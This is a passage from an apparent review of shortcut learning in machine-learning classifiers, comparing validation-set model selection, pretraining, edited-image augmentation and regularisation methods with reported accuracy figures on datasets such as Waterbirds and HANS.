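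A small balanced validation set can be enough to choose between candidate classifiers. If B matches the label in half of the set's examples, a classifier that follows A gets 90% accuracy and one that follows B gets 50%, a difference that 100 examples would almost certainly reveal. Many methods presented as not needing shortcut labels depend on such a set. *Sebra* (2025), for instance, uses a small supervised validation set to tune the hyperparameters of even the unsupervised methods in its experiments.

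Worst-class accuracy can partly replace this set. Yang and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training on six datasets, and worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower than with the best possible stopping point. When they used overall accuracy instead, it was 15 points lower. But worst-class accuracy can't reveal a shortcut whose errors are spread evenly over the classes and rare in the validation data.

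Pretraining supplies features learned from other data, so a simple remedy can be enough. On Alavi's Waterbirds images, retraining only the final layer of a pretrained network on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. On cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, where the network started from random weights, the same two methods gave 19.0% and 71.3%. However, pretraining doesn't identify which feature is spurious, and the pretraining data may contain the same shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found images of cartons with watermarks in a dataset used to train CLIP models, and those models also relied on the watermark.

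Edited images add the information that a certain change shouldn't affect the label, which is powerful if the edits are correct. Alavi corrected only the background's correlation and let 5% of the edits swap the bird for one of the other class without changing the label, and worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### How do proponents of general methods respond?

Researchers who propose methods for unknown shortcuts generally accept that they need an assumption. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) states this explicitly and notes that a common choice is to assume an ERM-trained model is biased and use that bias to correct it, as Just Train Twice does.

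Li, Liu and colleagues argue that one representation gives incomplete and noisy evidence, and that a bias hidden in one may be clearer in another, so they combine groupings of the examples from several representations. This could find more shortcuts, but the impossibility result still applies, because the choice of representations is itself an assumption about which features matter. Lin and colleagues similarly use auxiliary information to infer the environments, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for this to identify the stable features.

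A penalty that doesn't distinguish core from spurious features can also do harm. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that regularisation against shortcuts sometimes suppresses causal features too.

Identifying the shortcut isn't always necessary, however, if one can list many changes that shouldn't affect the label. Alavi trained language models on MultiNLI, then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. Training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting gave 64.7% accuracy, compared with at most 62.8% for methods that tried to select the relevant kinds and 59.0% for ERM.
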